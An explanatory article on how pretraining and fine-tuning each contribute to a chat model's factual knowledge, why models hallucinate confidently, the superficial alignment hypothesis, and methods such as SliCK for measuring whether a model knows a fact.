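# What a chat model knows beyond its fine-tuning data, and why it answers confidently when it does not know

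## The two stages of training and the two kinds of gap they leave

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then on a much smaller set of example conversations and graded answers. Chat models answer many factual questions correctly from what they learned in training, but they also state falsehoods in the same confident tone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

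*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, gives one wrong answer from each of three chatbots about Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT named "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

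The same models could easily have named the capital of France. They can answer that question but invent an answer to the other because of what each stage of training contributes.

### From base model to chat model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer gathers web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model can predict well what follows "The capital of France is" only if its parameters encode the fact in some form, so it acquires knowledge of the world as a by-product of learning to predict text. As OpenAI points out, none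 of the text is labeled true or false, and the model receives only examples of fluent language.

The result is the base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on requests paired with example answers and learns to reproduce those answers word for word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers add a step between the two, where the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

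The grading is simple in outline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all its training data. An answer to a mathematics problem scores 1 if it matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. Programs have to pass test cases, and for open-ended chat a second language model awards a score between 0 and 1. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer receives an "advantage", its score minus the group's mean:

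A = r − mean(r)

Suppose two of eight answers to a problem are correct. The mean score is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, a phase they call midtraining, and on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. For the smaller of the two versions that reason step by step, SFT used about 2.27 million examples, the preference step 200,000 pairs of answers, and RL about 105,000 requests. *Operationalising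 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for the whole Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the total. For a second open model, it puts the share at about a third of one percent.

Other developers report similar figures. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, started from models already trained on 15 trillion tokens, added 2 to 4 trillion more, and then fine-tuned on 3.7 million text conversations, plus images and audio. Fine-tuning takes more time than these ratios suggest. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model needed about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and 9 for fine-tuning, partly because the team ran each fine-tuning step several times with different settings.

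The order of the steps is fairly standard, though developers vary it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then RL, before a single model learns to imitate them all. The stages can also overlap. The Olmo 3 team included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for fine-tuning, so even its base model had been trained on this kind of text.

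### Does the fine-tuning data set the limit?

Many people who build a chatbot on their own data assume that it will answer from that data alone. In a thread titled *If fine tuned model's answers limited to Trained data only?*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked whether a GPT model trained on personal data would draw only on that data or also on what it had learned before. One reply was "Both if I am not mistaken." In another reply, a user said that fine-tuning adds no new information and only teaches the model how to behave, and recommended a searchable database for the documents.

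The first reply is correct. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and adjusts them, so most of what pretraining stored remains. The make-up of the fine-tuning data also supports this reply. About seven in ten of the SFT examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model are mathematics, science or programming, and two million examples of any kind could hold only a small fraction of the geography, history and medicine that people ask chat models about. The second reply is somewhat overstated, because training on any text can leave some of its content in the parameters. But it describes the main tendency correctly, and it resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining.

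Fine-tuning does change how stored information reaches the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions. He trained simple classifiers, or "probes", on the models' internal states and checked whether the models' answers used the information the probes found. When judging the truth of statements with and without a negation, the probes scored perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several base models nevertheless answered badly, and fine-tuning fixed their answers. In a second task, telling human from AI authorship in German texts, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, although the probes still separated the two classes well. Authorship is a property of a text the model is given, so that result is only weak evidence about recalling facts. Even so, both tasks show that a fine-tuned model's answer can fail to reflect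 the information inside it.

### Two kinds of coverage

If knowledge comes mostly from one stage and behaviour mostly from the other, a model can lack either. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two gaps in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model tends to give a plausible but false answer when a question falls outside what pretraining covered, and a nonsensical one when a request falls outside what fine-tuning covered.

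Pretraining coverage is the degree to which the pretraining text supports a given fact. Country capitals appear many times, whereas the birthday of a little-known person may appear once or never. A model can correctly spell a sentence it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a name to a birthday, so the model depends on repetition to learn it. OpenAI compares the task to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it cannot learn to tell the animals' birthdays from their pictures, however many it is given.

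In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that, in a simplified setting, a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts of one type should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound applies to base models, and later training can lower the rate.

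Fine-tuning coverage is whether the fine-tuning data contained requests of a given kind. Requests can differ in form, such as their length, format or available tools, and it can be hard to foresee which kind will be missing. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on texts of at most 16,384 tokens. Its score on a test of finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens then fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts did not change. The base model had the ability, and fine-tuning without long examples removed almost all of it. The team added another round of SFT with long texts to restore it. A model that sees tools such as calculators and search functions only in conversations that use them never learns to answer without them, so the team also added descriptions of available tools to 131,557 conversations in which the model should answer directly.

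The two kinds of coverage combine into four cases. For example, a model's fine-tuning conversations might include plain factual questions but no crossword clues.

| | Fine-tuning included this kind of request | Fine-tuning did not include it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining supports the fact well** | "What is the capital of France?" The answer is usually right. | "Write a cryptic crossword clue whose answer is the capital of France." The model has the fact but may bungle the task, for example by replying "Paris" or by putting the answer in the clue. |
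| **Pretraining supports the fact poorly** | "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" The answer has the right form and invented content. | "Write a cryptic crossword clue whose answer is the first word of Adam Kalai's dissertation title." The clue may be malformed, its answer invented, or both. |

The dissertation question is what Kang and colleagues call unfamiliar. It resembles the fine-tuning examples in style but needs knowledge that the base model lacks. Fine-tuning has taught the model that an answer to such a question includes a title, a university and a year, but pretraining has not supplied those details. According to Kang and colleagues, the model then falls back on a "blind guess", a response that does well on average over the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

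Inventing facts is the more dangerous failure for anyone who judges a model. The person who asked for a crossword clue can see when it is bad, but a false dissertation title looks exactly like a true one and is discovered only when somebody checks. Training on more conversations about crossword clues will usually improve the clues, but it will not teach the model the title unless the title appears in those conversations. A developer who responds to invented facts by adding more well-formed factual answers may only make the inventions better formed.

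### Hallucination, confabulation, abstention, calibration

OpenAI defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. This includes errors that don't come from gaps in knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting the letters in the question, so better pretraining coverage of facts would not have helped.

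Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) uses it for cases in which a model answers without enough knowledge, so that repeated attempts produce arbitrary or incompatible responses. Kalai's three birthdays are an example. A popular misconception that the model picked up from its training text and repeats every time is a hallucination but not a confabulation.

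Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. It is a third outcome besides right and wrong, and leaving it out can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 percent of the questions and the older o4-mini on 24 percent, which suggests that they knew about the same amount. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and was wrong on 26 percent, while o4-mini abstained on 1 percent and was wrong on 75 percent.

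Calibration is agreement between how sure a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it should rain in 30 percent of those cases. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date has about one chance in 365 of being right. But its answer has to name a particular date, and a reader who doesn't see the probabilities can't tell that answer from one the model had learned.

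### Closed-book answers and search

A chat model's answers to closed-book questions show what it knows, because it must answer them from its own parameters, without documents or search. Many chat products can now search the web, and once the model has a page with the right title, it no longer matters much whether pretraining covered the fact. The forum reply that recommended a searchable database proposed the same remedy on a smaller scale, which is usually good advice for a company's own documents.

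Closed-book behaviour still matters even when a model can search. Some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, are on no page, and OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, whatever a model's size or ability to search. Li and Du note that a model can also depart from the documents it retrieved while sounding just as confident. And in many products the model decides whether to search. Fine-tuning shapes that decision, as the Apertus team's precautions over tools illustrate, and a model that wrongly skips the search answers from its parameters.

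## Finding out which stage of training a model's knowledge came from

Some developers publish the base model alongside the chat model they made from it. Asking both models the same closed-book question can show where an answer came from. If the base model gives the right answer, the chat model did not need fine-tuning to learn it.

The base model only continues text, so it needs a prompt that it can answer by continuing. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, put a few finished statements before an unfinished one. To ask for the area of Vygozero, a Russian lake, they gave the areas of Lake Victoria (68,800 square kilometres) and Lake Constance (536) in sentences of the same form, followed by "The total area of Vygozero is". The most likely continuation is then a number. Their full prompts for areas used five such examples, ranging from small to large to avoid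 biasing the model towards one size. The prompt should also leave out the markers that separate the turns of a chat. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, produced gibberish when the prompt included them.

A single answer can be right or wrong by luck, so Khalil and Mourad asked for 100 areas in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers each time. They counted an answer as right if it was within 5 percent of the true figure. For each model, they counted how often the most frequent answer to a question was right and how often at least one answer was right.

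| Model | Most frequent answer right: base | Most frequent answer right: chat | Right at least once: base | Right at least once: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

The scores are slightly too high because the researchers reported each model's score with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 questions. But they did this for every model, and no chat model beat its base model.

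### What each outcome shows

When the base and chat models both answer correctly, the fact came from pretraining, or from the midtraining that many developers add before they release a base model. Well-known facts usually fall into this group. In a larger test of six kinds of fact, Khalil and Mourad found almost no difference on which countries border each other (the base version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.958 and the chat version 0.946). On areas, the base version scored 0.820 and the chat version 0.617.

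When only the base model is right, the model learned the fact in pretraining, and fine-tuning impaired its recall. The chat format did not cause this in Gemma-3-27B, because the chat model did no better (58 percent) with the base model's prompt. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the model forgot facts it had learned. But it may still store them, since a dozen samples can easily miss an answer that a model rarely produces. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) examined the internals of several models and found that fine-tuning does not change where they store facts, which fits difficulty retrieving facts at least as well as erasure. The damage also depends on the fine-tuning run, as the small losses in Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo show.

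The result is hardest to interpret when only the chat model answers correctly. Fine-tuning may have added the fact, or the base model may already have known it but the prompt failed to bring it out. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, warn that the most likely continuation of a prompt can be a wrong answer. For example, a textbook may print "Answer: C" and then explain why C is incorrect. They were writing about reasoning tests, but the same applies to facts. Including worked examples with correct answers in the prompt reduces the problem but can't remove it.

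Writing out intermediate steps also affects how much a model recalls. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which write such steps before they answer, recall facts better than the ordinary chat versions. But prompting the ordinary versions to search step by step closed most of the gap, so they must have stored much of what they had failed to recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models did 6.9 percent worse on average when made to skip the steps. A fair comparison therefore lets both models reason or neither. It also helps to try more wordings of the question and, where the developer has published the fine-tuning data, to search it for the answer before crediting fine-tuning with a fact.

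If both models fail, the fact may be missing, or both may be suffering a recall failure. This test can't tell those two apart.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for fine-tuning) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text includes many kinds of writing, such as exam papers, forum arguments and encyclopedia entries, and on this view fine-tuning picks out the manner of a helpful assistant. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and reasoned that, if it is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

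The hypothesis makes a claim about facts, skills and style. Facts are items such as the area of a lake. Skills are procedures that work on new material, such as solving a word problem or translating a sentence. Style covers tone, layout, greetings and refusals. Evidence about one is often of little use for judging the other two, and much of the later argument comes from treating them as one.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning.

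They then showed crowd workers pairs of answers to 300 test requests, one from LIMA and one from another model, and asked which was better. The workers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RL. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half excellent and failing six.

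A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the hypothesis. None of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples had several turns, and in live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and fine-tuned again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Thirty examples are very few to teach a model to follow a conversation from scratch, so the model probably had most of that skill already.

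The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it sounds because the 43 percent includes ties, as an online critique titled *MetaAI* points out. LIMA won outright 18 percent of the time and GPT-4 57 percent. The critique estimates that without ties, LIMA would have won 29 percent and GPT-4 71 percent. It also criticises Zhou and colleagues for not running standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that human judgement is generally better than most benchmarks, partly because models may have seen the test questions in training.

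The missing benchmarks do matter for facts, though, because a reader comparing two fluent answers can easily overlook a false detail. In one of the published sample conversations, LIMA writes a story about a time traveller at the first Moon landing. In its first two versions Neil Armstrong steps out first, but in a later, more vivid version Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. LIMA's results are good evidence about style and some evidence about skills. They bear on facts only indirectly, through the inference that 1,000 examples could hardly contain the information needed to answer 300 varied requests.

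### Chat behaviour from a prompt alone

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that involves no fine-tuning. They placed the same 1,011-token text before every request to a base model. The text described a helpful, honest assistant and gave three sample requests with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 800 requests from 1 to 5 on each of several qualities.

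The base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.50 on factuality with this prompt, and the developer's own fine-tuned version scored 4.29. For the largest Llama 2 model, the scores were 4.65 and 4.54. Only the small Llama 2 model did slightly worse than its chat version, with 4.16 against 4.26. The prompt's three fixed examples, one of them about renewable energy, cannot have supplied the facts for hundreds of unrelated requests, so the facts came from pretraining. Fine-tuning even seems to have made Mistral-7B lose one of these facts. When asked whether the Facebook company had changed its name, the base model correctly answered that it had become Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not.

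Lin and colleagues also compared models token by token. They had a chat model write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same request and preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first.

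These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from what the chat model has already written, so it only has to continue a good beginning. Many tokens are also easy to predict from grammar alone, and one changed token can alter the whole answer.

Later tests found larger gaps. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and a second model grades each answer from 1 to 10. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use, averaged 6.50 with the prompt, while the finished GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Most of the difference came from the follow-ups, where the base model scored 5.04 and the finished one 9.03. Adding examples to the prompt helped a little,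 but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

Some of the apparent effect of the prompt came from the settings that control how the program picks each token. With suitable settings, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first requests without examples in the prompt and 7.00 with them. The chat version scored about the same whatever the settings. Fine-tuning had made good answers reliable, which is useful in a product even when the base model can produce equally good ones.

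### Skills that keep improving with more examples

If fine-tuning only selected a format, performance should stop rising after a few hundred examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on four kinds of task: school mathematics, questions that need several steps of recall, programming, and following detailed instructions. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to as many as 10,000, and tested each on standard benchmarks. Accuracy followed a power law:

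P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36 percent after 100 examples, 48 percent after 1,000 and 62 percent after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. In programming, b is 23.43 for the same model, and each doubling multiplies the score by only about 1.03. Each additional example helped less, but performance on these tasks was still improving when all the data had been used.

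Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors almost disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. This separates style from skill quite clearly, but it does not show whether the model was acquiring new reasoning ability or learning to apply what it had, and the researchers allow for both.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA experiment, it chose the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version 0.24 percent, so relying on these votes alone would mean picking the version that solves far fewer problems.

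For their last experiment, which was about facts, they collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama-3-8B ends. They wrote two questions about each event. One was direct, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other took two steps, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions that contained nothing about the events. The numbers are correct answers out of 100.

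| | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Fine-tuned on multi-step questions: direct | Fine-tuned on multi-step questions: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After further fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, even if SFT teaches new ones slowly. The two-step columns are more informative than the direct-question columns, because the fine-tuning on the events used the direct questions, so the model may have memorized the answers to those. Practice with multi-step questions improved the model's use of facts without supplying the facts themselves. It raised the two-step score from 37 to 55, and from 34 to 71 when the prompt contained the event.

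The first row of the table also shows how easy it is to underrate a base model. The score on direct questions rose from 8 to 32 although the model had learned nothing new about the events, so it must already have been able to recall or guess some of the answers. Part of the base model's low score is due to the form of the test, because the researchers gave it no worked examples in its prompts.

### How much a changed output layer can do

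Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of fine-tuning is superficial. A language model's final layer turns the output of the earlier layers into a probability for each possible next token. They trained only this layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat model's choices, and counted whatever the altered model gained as superficial.

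The altered model gained all of the chat model's improvement in avoiding unsafe and toxic answers. It gained 78 percent of the improvement on average on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative, and 58 percent on school mathematics. In one problem about a bakery order, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The altered model set out the steps properly and found the right cost of each item, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

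The altered model had learned the layout of a good solution and gained some of the skill as a result, because writing the steps in order makes the right answer more likely. TruthfulQA doesn't measure only stored facts, because a model can also raise its score by changing how it responds to a misleading question.

### Measuring the hypothesis by the length of a program

Much of this dispute comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues offer a measurable version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task. For a task T and a target score δ, the complexity is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

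C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90 percent of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language, plan a solution and calculate. Now suppose that the program may call on a pretrained model, whose parameters are written θ and do not count towards its length. The complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ), and the difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

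I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many complex tasks of practical interest. There is no fixed line between short and long, so the researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so they looked for short ones in three ways, each of which matches an earlier argument for the hypothesis:

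- The program contains a prompt with a few worked examples, as in the work of Lin and colleagues.
- The program contains some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers, as with LIMA. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it predicts well takes up very little space.
- The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model.

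A program's length is the size of its code plus any prompt, examples or adapter, not counting standard software libraries. Every result is an upper limit because a shorter program may exist.

The base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems on their own. One of the programs, only 4,358 bits long (about half a kilobyte), raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2 percent, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 percent. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, another program of about half a kilobyte raised the score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Half a kilobyte is too small to hold a method for solving word problems or a French dictionary, so the base models already had these skills.

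The last few points required much longer programs. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4 percent only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developer's own fine-tuning, the model scored up to 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved its score. The smaller Olmo 3 model showed a less extreme version of the same pattern, with its base version needing about 600 kilobytes for its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that fine-tuning shortens the program needed to reach it.

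The figure of 6.2 gigabytes probably overstates what the base model lacked. It is roughly the size of a complete new copy of the model, with three billion parameters at 16 bits each. In principle, a program could instead store the GSM8K training data, which takes up only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and repeat the training. The fall to about a kilobyte also calls for caution, because the developers of both models had included GSM8K training material, or questions derived from it, in their fine-tuning data. Some of the information had therefore moved from the program into the model.

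### Which readings of the hypothesis survive

For skills, the power laws rule out one reading of the hypothesis, that a handful of examples brings a model to its best performance, and the program lengths are consistent with this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because their version of the hypothesis always names a target score, and the last few points on any task may need a great deal of information. They also reject the test that Chen and colleagues used. They see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to the output layer, and training only that layer of the smaller Olmo 3 model gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

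Only a weaker version of the original claim holds for skills. A model acquires most of its skills during pretraining, so a little further information is enough for good performance, but more fine-tuning continues to make the model better and more reliable. The original claim holds up well for style. Format errors disappear within 100 examples, and a one-page prompt produces most of a chat assistant's manner, though not its consistency over several turns.

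Facts need a separate argument, because mathematics, translation and instruction following hardly test them. One short prompt can bring out a skill for every problem of its kind, but facts that follow no pattern must be specified one by one. Picking out one date among 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so a thousand unrelated birthdays need at least 8,500 bits, not counting the names. That is nearly twice the length of the program that took Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent in mathematics. If a short prompt makes a base model answer thousands of varied factual questions correctly, the answers must already be in its parameters.

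Good evidence supports the claim that most of a chat model's facts come from pretraining, but the news events show that some do not. Fine-tuning can also make facts from pretraining harder to retrieve, as it did for the areas of lakes and countries in Gemma-3-27B. A developer who tested only the chat model would wrongly conclude that pretraining had never covered these facts.

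## Measuring whether a model knows a particular fact

When a base model and its chat version both fail to give a fact, comparing them can't show whether they lack the fact or have stored it but fail to recall it. To find out, researchers ask about the same fact many times under different conditions.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know. To identify these facts, they needed a method that could test the model on tens of thousands of facts. They called their method SliCK, for "Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge". They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-M and questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built from a public database of facts.

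### The SliCK procedure

For each type of question, the researchers drew ten random sets of four solved examples. One prompt about the occupation of the geneticist Ron Konopka began with the occupations of four other people: film director, actor, philosopher and politician. Ten sets are better than one because the choice of examples affects the answer.

The model then answers each prompt 17 times. One answer is "greedy", meaning that the program always takes the most probable next token. The other 16 are sampled, so the program draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities. At T = 1 they are unchanged. Lowering T increasingly favours the more probable tokens, and at T = 0 the answer is greedy. SliCK samples at T = 0.5.

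This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and a program checks each against the reference answer. The measure P_Correct is the share that are right, calculated separately for the two kinds:

P_Correct(T = 0) = correct greedy answers / 10

P_Correct(T > 0) = correct sampled answers / 160

These two numbers place each fact in one of four categories. The shares are those that Gekhman and colleagues found in EntityQuestions.

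| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
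| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Suppose the question is where Clara Voss, an invented botanist, was born, and the reference answer is Graz. The greedy answer is "Graz" for three of the ten prompts and "Vienna" for the other seven. Of the 160 sampled answers, 44 are "Graz" and the rest are "Vienna", "Linz" or "Munich". P_Correct is therefore 3/10 = 0.3 for the greedy answers and 44/160 = 0.275 for the sampled ones. The fact is MaybeKnown because some, but not all, of the greedy answers are correct. If all ten greedy answers were "Vienna", the fact would be WeaklyKnown as long as at least one sampled answer was "Graz".

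The shares vary greatly with the type of question. In the training set, 56 percent of the questions about which country something is in were HighlyKnown and 5 percent were Unknown. For questions about which record label represents a musician, the figures were 3 and 52 percent. Some of this difference may come from guessing, since there are far fewer countries than record labels and a place name often hints at its country.

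Nobody has a list of what a model knows, so researchers can only check the categories indirectly. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other facts, stopped when it did best on a separate set of questions, and tested it again. It answered at least 95 percent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly and fewer than 2 percent of the Unknown ones. When they used fewer than ten prompts to sort the facts, the model later got more of the Unknown questions right, so the shorter test had missed some facts it knew.

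### Why "never answered correctly" does not prove ignorance

If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the right answer never appears in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer that appears in 1.9 percent of attempts has a 5 percent chance of being absent from 160 attempts. With 20 attempts, an answer that appears about 14 percent of the time has the same chance of being absent.

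The low temperature makes rare answers even rarer. Suppose the first token determines the answer, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 90 percent and the right one 10 percent. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the right token's probability falls to 1.2 percent. The chance that it never appears in 160 samples is then about 14 percent, whereas at T = 1 it would be practically zero.

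A hint can also bring out an answer that asking repeatedly does not. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models a definition and asked for the word. The models failed to produce 15 to 29 percent of the English words in any of 21 attempts. Qwen2.5-72B always answered "isolationism" when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 samples, compared with none of 20 without the hint.

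Across the English failures, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points compared with another 20 attempts without it. Those attempts recovered about 11 percent, and giving a wrong letter worked less well than giving none. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the letter may help partly by narrowing the search, so a model could sometimes work out the word from the definition and the letter.

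Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a similar test with facts. They took questions that 16 open chat models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the right answer. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Supplying a random token instead made every model less accurate.

The first token can give away much of the answer, as "Abra" does when the answer is a US president. But the hint worked much better when the model had been close to the right answer, correcting about two-thirds of the errors where the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice and under a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. The models could also solve most of the corrected questions without the hint if they wrote out some reasoning first, which is better evidence that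 they had stored the answers.

### Hidden knowledge

Another approach is to look inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. They pair every right candidate answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in the right order:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

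K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. An internal score can use the network's states as it processes the question and answer. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

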